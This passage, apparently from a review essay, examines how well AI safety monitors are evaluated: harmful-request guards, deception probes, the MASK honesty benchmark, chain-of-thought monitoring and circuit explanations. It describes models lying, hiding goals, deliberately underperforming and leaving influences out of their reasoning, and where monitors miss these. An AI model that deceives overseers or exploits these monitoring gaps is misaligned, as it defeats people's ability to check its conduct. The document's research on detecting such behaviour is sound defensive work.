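| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The guard in the third row flagged nearly all the harmful requests, but it had learned to flag indirect wording itself. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed most of the resulting false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall. For the guard in the fourth row, average recall also rose from 44% to 55% on 24 benchmarks not used in its training.

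The last column shows that even the final version raises false alarms on harmless requests containing alarming words 12 times as often as the original guard. An evaluator who checked only ordinary WildChat prompts would not have noticed, because every version flags about 1% of those by design. The total number of false alarms in use depends on how many harmless requests contain such words, which will differ between, say, a programming assistant and a homework helper.

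### Why deception is hard to label

Other monitors look for deception by the AI model itself. Many are activation probes, since a model that hides its aims may show no sign of this in its replies. People can usually agree on whether a request is harmful by reading it, but whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and intends, which nobody can observe directly.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the deceptive examples in a test should all be clear cases of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Simpler kinds of deception, such as trained reflexes, may have different causes inside the model. If a test included both, a detector that caught every strategic lie might score lower for missing the reflexes, and one that caught only reflexes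 could score well but be useless against a scheming model.

Smith and colleagues also argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to change what Alice believes. Another difficulty is role-play. One test prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent's rigid posture and expressionless face, then assured the President that everything was secure. The benchmark would label that reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept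 to that identity under questioning, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Existing labels seem unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a language model check the labels in a public test set where models may give wrong answers to avoid assisting with something harmful. The checker disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. It can also make mistakes, so these aren't exact error rates.

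The case for testing only on strategic deception is strongest when the claim is that a detector would catch a scheming model. But an operator may also want to stop a model from misleading customers by reflex. Smith and colleagues accept that such behaviour does harm, but they think developers can measure and correct it by ordinary means because the model isn't trying to evade the tests. They also argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies would fail on strategic ones, though they don't predict failure.

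### Dropping the ambiguous replies

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) discards replies that an AI judge labels ambiguous. These made up less than 1% of the replies from a large Llama model and 5.6% of those from a small one, so excluding them could change an error rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. But the judge could check each reply against facts supplied with the prompt. Ambiguous replies are likely to be more common in ordinary conversations, which don't come with such facts.

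In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrow their claim along with their test set. Their probes look for knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements the model believes are false, and aren't meant to detect deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true. In one test, they asked Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions. An AI judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. They counted replies above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and left out the rest. Every probe had an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

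That figure doesn't cover replies the judge scored at 50, which might be half-truths or careful evasions. The data behind the autism classifier also lacked intermediate cases.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee high recall, even on clear cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure to deceive, reports a probe with an AUC of 0.979 that caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsified claims at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Recall at a strict threshold also depends on how researchers set the threshold. The 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold differently from the method described in the paper. When they corrected this, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

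In use, the detector will also score the ambiguous replies. Suppose that 1,000 replies include 30 clear lies, 870 clearly honest replies and 100 ambiguous ones. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 24 of the lies and about nine of the honest replies, so someone who relied on the test would expect about 33 alarms, nearly three-quarters of them correct. If the detector also flags half of the ambiguous replies, it raises about 83 alarms, 50 of them for a kind of reply that the test left out.

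When a photograph in the Danish eye study was ungradable, specialists could settle the diagnosis by taking a better photograph. Evaluators may have no similar way to resolve an ambiguous reply. Smith and colleagues think the beliefs of current language models may sometimes be underdetermined, in which case no further evidence could settle whether the model was lying. Evaluators can still report how often the detector flags ambiguous replies, because this doesn't require knowing which replies are lies.

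### How MASK counts replies that fit neither label

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, keep such replies in the total. MASK, the source of the secret service prompt, pressures a model to make a false statement about a fact, and separately asks about the same fact in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, the reply counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues separately record cases where the model evades the question under pressure or shows no consistent belief. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so these cases raise it as much as honest replies do.

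The first two columns below come from their results, and the others follow from them.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest, as a share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

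Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same honesty score, although Claude was openly honest more than twice as often. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored highest of all 32 models, but it usually evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. As with chatbots that decline factual questions, the score can support a claim about how often a model lies, but not the claim that a model with a higher score is more likely to tell the truth.

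Ren and colleagues also found that larger models tended to have lower honesty scores. Small models more often lack a consistent belief, so the researchers repeated the analysis without the cases where a model had none. The relationship weakened but did not disappear, so including those cases explained only part of it.

In one check of its labels, MASK asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its previous reply had been truthful. GPT-4o's answers agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time, but the check excluded evasive replies and covered only those labeled as honest or as lies, about two-thirds of GPT-4o's total. A researcher who used MASK to test a deception detector would also have to decide whether to exclude the remaining third, because those replies have no label that a detector could match.

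### Tests made of lies that someone could already detect

To prove that a model lied, researchers must establish what it believed. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is itself a form of lie detection. A test set of proven lies therefore contains only lies that at least one method could expose, and they warn that such lies may be "by construction, more detectable" than others. Epstein's rule of dropping questions that no model answered correctly has a similar effect.

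Researchers trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning revealed what it was hiding. They tested two activation probes and a third detector that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions. These had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the replies had been selected for reasoning that revealed the lie. If anything, this selection should have made the lies easier to detect, so it can't explain the other detectors' low accuracy.

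Hollinsworth and colleagues later had more success with probes trained on about 153,000 transcripts. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and again kept only clear lies and clear honest denials. The AUC was above 90% for five models and just over 80% for two. But a much simpler check, based on how strongly the model favoured admitting or denying that it had lied, did about as well in the median case.

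On the eighth model, which deliberately does badly at mathematics, the AUC was only 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working correctly, because the model may not have believed that it had this goal. Their evidence includes a rise in AUC to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. They may be right, but they placed this failure outside the probe's domain after seeing the result. An operator checking whether a model is underperforming on purpose would still have received no warning.

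### Harms that no benchmark lists

All these test sets begin with a list of harms or lies that somebody thought to include. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that anyone who works only from the list will miss the harms it leaves out. Automated attacks find more weaknesses in AI models than human testers do on standard benchmarks. Gaikwad disagrees with people who conclude from this that human testers are becoming unnecessary, because the benchmarks measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list, not whether the list is complete.

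Gaikwad draws a parallel with cash machines. Academic cryptographers spent years judging systems by the security of their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed bank fraud in 1993, he found that thieves had exploited faulty installations and careless procedures, which the cryptographers hadn't been testing, and had almost never broken the mathematics.

To look for such a gap in a current model, Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B in six languages with requests from HarmBench, one of the benchmarks Karne used. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe replies to 375 requests, or 9.3%. Gaikwad also tried 25 requests for copyrighted text but left them out, because the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics regardless of its safety training. Gaikwad explains this exclusion, which is reasonable for a test of safety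 training.

The experiment is small, and software both translated the requests and marked the replies. No Yoruba speaker checked the replies marked unsafe in that language, for example. The 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests would. Because Gaikwad translated an existing list, the result shows that an English test can miss failures in other languages, but not that the list lacks whole categories of harm. The argument that categories are missing rests mainly on precedents such as the cash machines.

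Karne's recall figures have the same gap, because all 647 requests were in English. If other models resemble Llama 3.1 8B, they will answer a larger share of harmful requests in some other languages, and a monitor's recall on those requests could be higher or lower than in English. An evaluator could measure that recall by translating the requests and repeating the test. But if nobody has listed a category of harm, there are no requests to translate and its share of real use is unknown, so nobody can bound the overall error rate.

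## Chain-of-thought monitoring tested where reasoning is needed

Some monitors read a language model's chain of thought, the notes it writes before it answers, rather than the user's request or the model's activations. The model produces each short piece of text in a single pass through its network, which allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so it does better on hard problems if it can write down intermediate results and build on them. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, searches these notes for signs of cheating, sabotage or other behaviour that the final answer may not reveal.

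A monitor can work only with what the chain of thought contains. Some studies have found that models often leave out what influenced their answers, and others have found that they almost never do. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A model that could have answered without written reasoning has little need to write down what influenced it. Several researchers therefore treat tasks that require written reasoning as the method's applicability domain.

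### The hint experiment

Researchers can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, so they introduce a possible reason themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they conclude that it used the hint and check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In April 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that when models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as information gained through unauthorized access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Anthropic also trained models to follow hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to follow them in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint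 less than 2% of the time.

Later figures are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it influenced their answers. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Scores also depend heavily on the grading method. One automated method gave Qwen3.5-27B 68.3% and another gave it 98.9%, so a single percentage is a weak basis for judging a model.

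*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. This is a fair point about what a chain of thought is, but it is less help to an operator, who misses the hint's influence whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

Anthropic itself raised another limitation, which is that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning. The 25% and 39% therefore come from conditions where a monitor is least likely to succeed.

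### METR's three exclusions

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, included cases where the model needs to reason in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It wrote 131 clues to the answers of mathematics problems. Some state the answer outright, while others require work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. To find out which clues need reasoning, METR gave each model the clue alone and told it to answer immediately. It classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model was right at most 1% of the time over 100 variations. Every model could immediately solve the three kinds of clue METR had copied from Anthropic.

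METR then narrowed the test in three steps.

To rule out lucky answers, METR first dropped every problem that the model solved in any of ten attempts without a clue. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 multiple-choice science questions twice without clues, the model got 52 wrong on the first run and 16 of those right on the second. If the second run had included clues, each of those 16 answers could have been mistaken for a case of the model using a clue and concealing it. METR also replaced multiple choice with problems whose answers are whole numbers, which are much harder to guess.

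Next, METR kept only the clues that the model solved at least 95% of the time when allowed to write out its reasoning. Among the harder clues, this left those that the model almost never solves without written reasoning and almost always solves with it. METR argues that if the reasoning makes that much difference, it probably contains some information about the clue.

Finally, METR kept only clues that the model reliably used, at least 95% of the time for the two Claude models and 60–70% for Qwen3. By default, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time and worked on the mathematics instead. METR worried that the few runs in which it used a clue would be unusual. For example, a model might use clues mainly when it was also inclined to hide things, which would make its chain of thought look less informative than it usually is.

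This last rule would have excluded nearly all the data, so METR wrote a prompt that labels the mathematics problem unsolvable and presents the clue as the problem to solve. METR calls the prompt "rather unnatural" and warns that it could make models mention the clues unusually often. This is the most serious doubt about the study, because a model told to work on the clue has no reason to hide that it did so, while a model that cheats against its instructions might.

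### Three cases in 21,272

METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that needed reasoning. In just three of them, a model plausibly neither showed how it worked out the clue nor mentioned that it was using one. Those three may be mislabelled, since a model that fails a problem ten times can still solve it on a later attempt.

The difference between 25% and nearly 100% reflects a change in the scoring standard as well as in the hints. Anthropic required the model to acknowledge the hint. METR also accepted reasoning that showed every major step of decoding it, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. By Anthropic's stricter standard, models were not reliably faithful even on complex hints. METR's looser standard suits monitoring better, because someone who sees a model counting letters in the middle of a geometry problem can tell that something is wrong.

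The 21,272 runs also provide much less evidence than that many independent tests would. They came from only about 55 clues that needed reasoning, many built from the same templates and repeated across three models, six prompts and about 100 problems. If models could decode 5% of all such clues silently, a random sample of 55 would still have a 6% chance of containing none of that kind, and METR's clues were not a random sample.

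METR then built a detector by giving OpenAI's o3 the problem, the notes and the answer, but not the clue, and asking it whether the model had used a clue. Across all the clues, including easy ones, the detector had a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 96.2%. Sensitivity still averaged 99% on clues that the model could always solve without notes, so in this test, counting only clues that require reasoning would have made little difference.

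Differences between the two sets of runs may also have helped the detector. The runs with a clue used problems too hard for the model, while the runs without one used problems it could solve, under different prompts. METR acknowledges that a monitor in use would face both kinds of behaviour in the same kind of conversation. The specificity also excludes every run in which the model got the problem wrong. The detector wrongly flagged 32 of the 846 correct runs, and 12 of those came from the 65 in which the prompt told the model to think like a caveman. That change in writing style raised the false positive rate from about 3% in the other runs to 18%.

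With a specificity of 96.2%, most of the detector's flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies involved a hidden shortcut, the detector would catch nearly all 10, but it would also flag about 380 replies that didn't involve one. METR considers the error rates acceptable for low-stakes monitoring but too high for uses such as ensuring that a model never hacks into an important system.

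METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) limits its claim to match its test. It says only that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for a monitor to detect that the model had used it.

### Diagnoses that need reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for failures within this favourable domain, using tasks that are hard to answer without written reasoning. In one task, a model reads a patient's details and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. They deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, instead of adding a hint, and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis.

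Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the detail included and p₀ the share without it. The effect of the detail is p₁ − p₀, and

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

is the smallest share of correct answers that the detail must have influenced. If π is the share of correct answers whose notes actually use the detail in their reasoning, the monitorability score is

M = π/R, with a maximum of 1

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Sex must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. If the model reasons from the patient's sex in its notes for only 2% of those answers, M is 0.1. Repeating the patient's sex in an opening summary doesn't count as reasoning from it.

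Bürger and colleagues calculated the score only when the effect was above 0.08 and the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. They set the first condition because they think a detail with a tiny effect may change the answer only in close cases and needn't appear in the notes. The second condition rules out the usual explanation for influences missing from the notes, that the model already had its answer and wrote the notes to justify it.

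With the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct thyroid diagnoses that met both conditions, but the notes almost never used it. A field that records a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%, and the notes used it just as rarely. The notes for a second medical dataset also rarely mentioned sex or age.

These omissions may have a harmless explanation. Normal laboratory values can differ between men and women, and a model might apply the right range without saying so, as a doctor might. Bürger and colleagues list this among several possible explanations and don't know which is correct. Their result shows that even when a model needs to reason to do a task, its chain of thought may not include everything that influenced its answer. But they tested only harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters, so the result doesn't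 show that a large model could hide a plan to cause harm.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that this kind of score is only an upper limit on the share of hint-caused answers that a monitor catches. They derive a lower limit too, (π + R − 1)/R, or zero if that is negative. These are the limits for a monitor that flags 70% of the answers matching a hint:

| Smallest share of answers caused by the hint (R) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
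|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the monitor has a perfect score but may have caught none of the answers that the hint caused. A high score with a small R is therefore weak evidence that monitoring works. A score near zero, such as the one for patient sex, is strong evidence of failure because even the upper limit is low. The table also shows why METR's first exclusion helps, since R is 100% and the two limits meet if the model never solves a problem without the clue.

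### Levels of necessity

METR and Bürger and colleagues both tested models that needed to reason, but they needed it for different things. METR's models needed their notes to decode the clue itself. The diagnostic models needed theirs to reach a diagnosis, though not necessarily to take account of the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues propose four levels to separate such cases:

| Level | What needs reasoning | Example with a patient's age |
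|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the disease at once |
| 1 | The answer | The model must convert laboratory units first, but can allow for age in one step at the end |
| 2 | The influence | Age slightly shifts many steps of the reasoning |
| 3 | The influence, in several consecutive steps mainly devoted to it | The model must work out what the patient's age implies |

They checked whether their own failures reached level 2. They took notes written without the patient's sex, cut them off where the model had settled on a diagnosis, then revealed the sex and asked for an answer. Revealing the sex this late produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it.

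They expect notes to become informative at level 3 if the task requires a long enough sequence of steps. METR's arithmetic clues probably belong there, which would reconcile the two studies. But this is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from artificial tasks.

Question difficulty is a poor substitute for these levels. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that monitoring worked less well on harder test questions, and Anthropic found the same tendency. A hard question can come with a hint that the model can use without reasoning. The model also has more reason to rely on a hint when the question is hard.

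### How filtering exaggerates an effect

All these studies keep only cases in which the hint or detail made a difference, and they estimate that difference from a limited number of runs. Suppose that knowing a patient's sex raises the share of correct answers from 47% to 53%. The true effect is six points, so the case should fail Bürger and colleagues' eight-point cutoff. But with 1,000 runs that include the patient's sex and 1,000 that omit it, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 19% chance of passing. The estimates that pass average about 9.2 points, roughly 1.5 times the true effect.

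If the researchers scored the notes on the same runs, they would expect the selection to inflate the measured effect of sex to about one and a half times its true size. Because the effect is in the denominator of M, M would come out about a third too low, and monitoring would look worse than it is.

The same noise raises a model's score when researchers pick the model because of that score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split the 500 tasks of the programming test SWE-bench Verified in half, picked the best model on one half and scored it on the other. The winner scored on average 1.96 percentage points higher on the half used to pick it. A statistical correction reduced the gap to 0.18 points.

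Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting on one set of runs and scoring on another. Bürger and colleagues used two batches of 1,000. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does the same on a smaller scale. Reflection sampled 30 responses to each question with the hint and 30 without. It used 18 of each to decide whether the hint had an effect and the other 12 of each to score the monitor. It then dropped any question for which the scoring responses showed no effect or a negative one, which reintroduces a little of the bias.

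With 18 responses, a question passes Reflection's significance test only if the hint changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 22 percentage points. An influence such as patient sex could easily fail this test. Reflection also gives no score if fewer than 10% of the questions showed a reliable effect. The comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has no score for deliberate underperformance because the prompts rarely induced it, so the missing score doesn't show whether a monitor would catch the behaviour.

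Xiong and colleagues include a case if the hint changes the output in at least 5% of instances. Their rule seems to apply to a whole set of questions, so it is closer to Reflection's 10% rule than to that paper's test of each question. Its lower threshold admits weaker influences. But 5% of their smallest test, 60 competition problems, is only three problems, and models often change their answers between runs by chance.

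Reflection concludes that Beam's reasoning "stays monitorable". This conclusion is broader than the test, because the score covers only strong influences. Even among those, the score was low when the model changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user.

### Coverage and recognition in use

None of these studies measured how often real tasks require written reasoning, so the share of real use their results cover is unknown. METR expects good coverage of complex misconduct, such as planning sabotage or writing code to fool a grader, but poor coverage of simpler behaviour, such as flattering a user or letting an applicant's race affect the review of a CV. The simpler behaviour may well be more common. The share will also change from model to model, because more capable models can do more without written reasoning. METR's results come from models released in 2025.

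An operator can check for level 1 while a system is in use. After the model answers, the operator asks the same question again, forces an immediate reply and measures how likely the model is to give its original answer. This takes little compute, but the diagnoses in which the influence of patient sex was concealed would have passed the check.

Checking for a higher level is much harder. The operator has to suspect a particular influence, remove it and compare many runs. For the thyroid data alone, Bürger and colleagues calculated that full sampling would take 23 million chains of thought, so they used a shortcut to reduce the number. The comparison gives only a rate over many replies, not which ones the detail influenced. METR's exclusions are no easier to apply, because they require the right answer to the problem and the content of the clue. A monitor in use has neither, so it will read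 notes from inside and outside the domain without distinguishing them.

METR suggests changing the task so that misconduct needs reasoning. A model may be able to tell a lie without writing out its reasoning, but if an operator questions two copies separately, both have to arrive at the same lie. Each copy would probably need to reason about what the other will say, and a monitor could look for that reasoning. METR didn't test the idea.

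## Circuit explanations tested where the model is right

A chain of thought can leave out what influenced an answer, so some researchers study the model's internal computation. Activation probes only detect a signal in that computation, whereas circuit analysis tries to explain how the model produces a behaviour. A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe accounts for one behaviour. They test it by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. They usually pick tasks that the model does well, so the tests contain few of its mistakes.

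The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. By their account, these heads find the names in the sentence, rule out any name that appears twice and output the one that remains.

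### What faithfulness measures

Wang and colleagues disabled each head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. This average keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated. They left the network's other layers running.

A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Let m be the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, averaged over all test prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing ways of finding circuits, define faithfulness as

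F = (m_circuit − m_empty)/(m_model − m_empty)

where m_empty is the value with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does, on average. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison, in which their circuit's average of 3.10 was 87% of the model's 3.56.

Both measures average scores instead of counting matching answers. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' prompts, so the other 0.7% hardly affect either measure.

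### Warnings from 2024

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this circuit's faithfulness depended heavily on the method used to disable the rest of the network, and that it varied widely between prompts. An average hides the variation between prompts, because those where the circuit favours the right name too strongly offset those where it favours it too weakly. They urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

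uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases in three published circuits. The indirect-object circuit often differed most from the model when the gift was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions also failed on ordinary inputs. The third, for choosing a year later than one already mentioned, held up well, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Such a check can be cheap. The largest discrepancy among 59 random prompts has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the 95th percentile for all prompts.

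Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed the prompt format by inserting a sentence such as "Mary was happy". Both names then appeared twice, so the three-step account no longer gave an answer. The model still tended to prefer the right name, though less strongly. The circuit's preference for that name was 1.285 times the model's, and 2.586 times with a further mention of Mary. This was an artifact of the test, which disabled the rest of the network and so cut the paths that carry Mary's repetition, leaving the circuit able to respond only to John's.

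They then searched for new circuits for the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 connections added to the original 110. The components therefore carried over to the new formats, but the original circuit no longer matched the model. That mismatch makes the circuit a worse explanation of the model, even if it does the task better.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

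In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes. They split prompts by whether the model chose the right answer, then counted how often the circuit chose the same answer as the model. When the model was wrong, the circuit counted as matching only if it chose the same wrong answer.

For the indirect-object task they used all 884 errors from a pool of 100,000 prompts, along with 10,000 correct answers. They tested Wang and colleagues' circuit and three kinds found by automated searches. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates the importance of every connection at once, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. These are the results with the disabled parts replaced by average values:

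| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The test allows only the two names in the sentence as answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right name instead. Wang and colleagues' circuit gave the right name for about 85% of the model's errors. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced the model's errors best, but it keeps a fifth of the model's connections.

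All three automated searches selected circuits for matching the model's full output, including its mistakes, rather than for giving right answers. The rarity of errors during the search also can't fully explain why the circuits match errors less often than correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues built a circuit for another model, Gemma 2 2B, on hard school science questions, 38% of the examples used in the search were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the errors.

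Circuits don't always match the model's correct answers more often than its errors. On the Python documentation task, an EAP-IG circuit matched 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors. A small gap between the two rates can also result from poor agreement on correct answers. Replacing disabled parts with values from another prompt, instead of averages, cut the gap for the hand-built Python circuit from 41 points to eight, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%.

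### Why a pooled score hides the missing errors

If the model is wrong on a share ε of prompts, a circuit's agreement with it over all prompts is

pooled agreement = (1 − ε)·(agreement when right) + ε·(agreement when wrong)

In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 26,000 new prompts. The model got 225 of them wrong, so ε was 0.87%. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 99.34% of the correct answers and 14.22% of the errors. The first row below converts these percentages into counts, and the other rows show how little the errors affect the total.

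| Explanation | Correct answers matched (of 25,775) | Errors matched (of 225) | Pooled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | 25,605 | 32 | 98.60% |
| The circuit, if it matched no errors | 25,605 | 0 | 98.48% |
| The circuit, if it matched every error | 25,605 | 225 | 99.35% |
| A rule that always gives the right name | 25,775 | 0 | 99.13% |

The circuit fails to reproduce 193 of the 225 errors, but this lowers its pooled score by only about three-quarters of a percentage point. The rule in the last row contains no information about the network and never reproduces an error, yet its pooled score is higher than the circuit's.

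Pooling does less harm when errors are common. The model for the Python task was wrong on 35% of prompts, and the hand-built circuit's pooled agreement on that task was about 62%, low enough to alert a reader.

### Restoring the omitted parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched GPT-2 small for parts missing from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The search rewarded additions that reproduced more errors and penalized any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers. It added 63 entries, each a head at a particular word position, to the original 26. On the 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

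The enlarged circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so pooled agreement rose only from 98.60% to 98.72%. That score alone would give little reason to more than triple the circuit's size.

Part of the improvement comes from size alone, since random additions of the same kind raised error agreement to a median of 29%, though none exceeded 41.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss on correct answers, gave 20.4% agreement. The search therefore found parts that matter for particular errors. The loss on correct answers may be larger than the main test suggests, because it was 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts, above the intended limit.

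Many of the recovered errors depended on which object was being given. When Zhang and colleagues gave the added heads information from the word "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone", the right name returned in 107 of the 137 cases. The three-step account has no role for the object. The romantic gifts in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's worst cases had also suggested that the account was missing something about the object.

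The object matters even more when the model can write any word. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 such sentences freely, and it failed on 61. These were 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and 19 of the other 255. They suggest excluding objects like this or reporting results by object. Reporting by object is better, because excluding the keys would raise accuracy from 79.7% to 92.5% and hide two-thirds of the failures. The 20% failure rate also shows how much the two-name test misses, because that test counts an error only when the model prefers the other name.

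### Close calls and tasks with too few errors

When a model makes an error, its top two answers may often have nearly equal scores, in which case a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by pairing each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin between the top two scores.

| Model, task and circuit | Correct answers matched, all | Correct answers matched, similar margins | Errors matched, similar margins |
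|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object, Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions, 2% of connections | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

Close calls explain little of the gap for Wang and colleagues' circuit and about a third of it for EAP-IG. For Llama, the gap reverses. The Llama circuit is unreliable on close calls in general, with no special weakness on errors, which differs from the diagnosis for GPT-2 small. The circuit still fails to reproduce 45% of Llama's errors, so this difference doesn't help someone investigating one. Several other gaps on science questions also shrank, but Gemma's gaps on the easier questions remained at 15 to 21 points for three circuit sizes.

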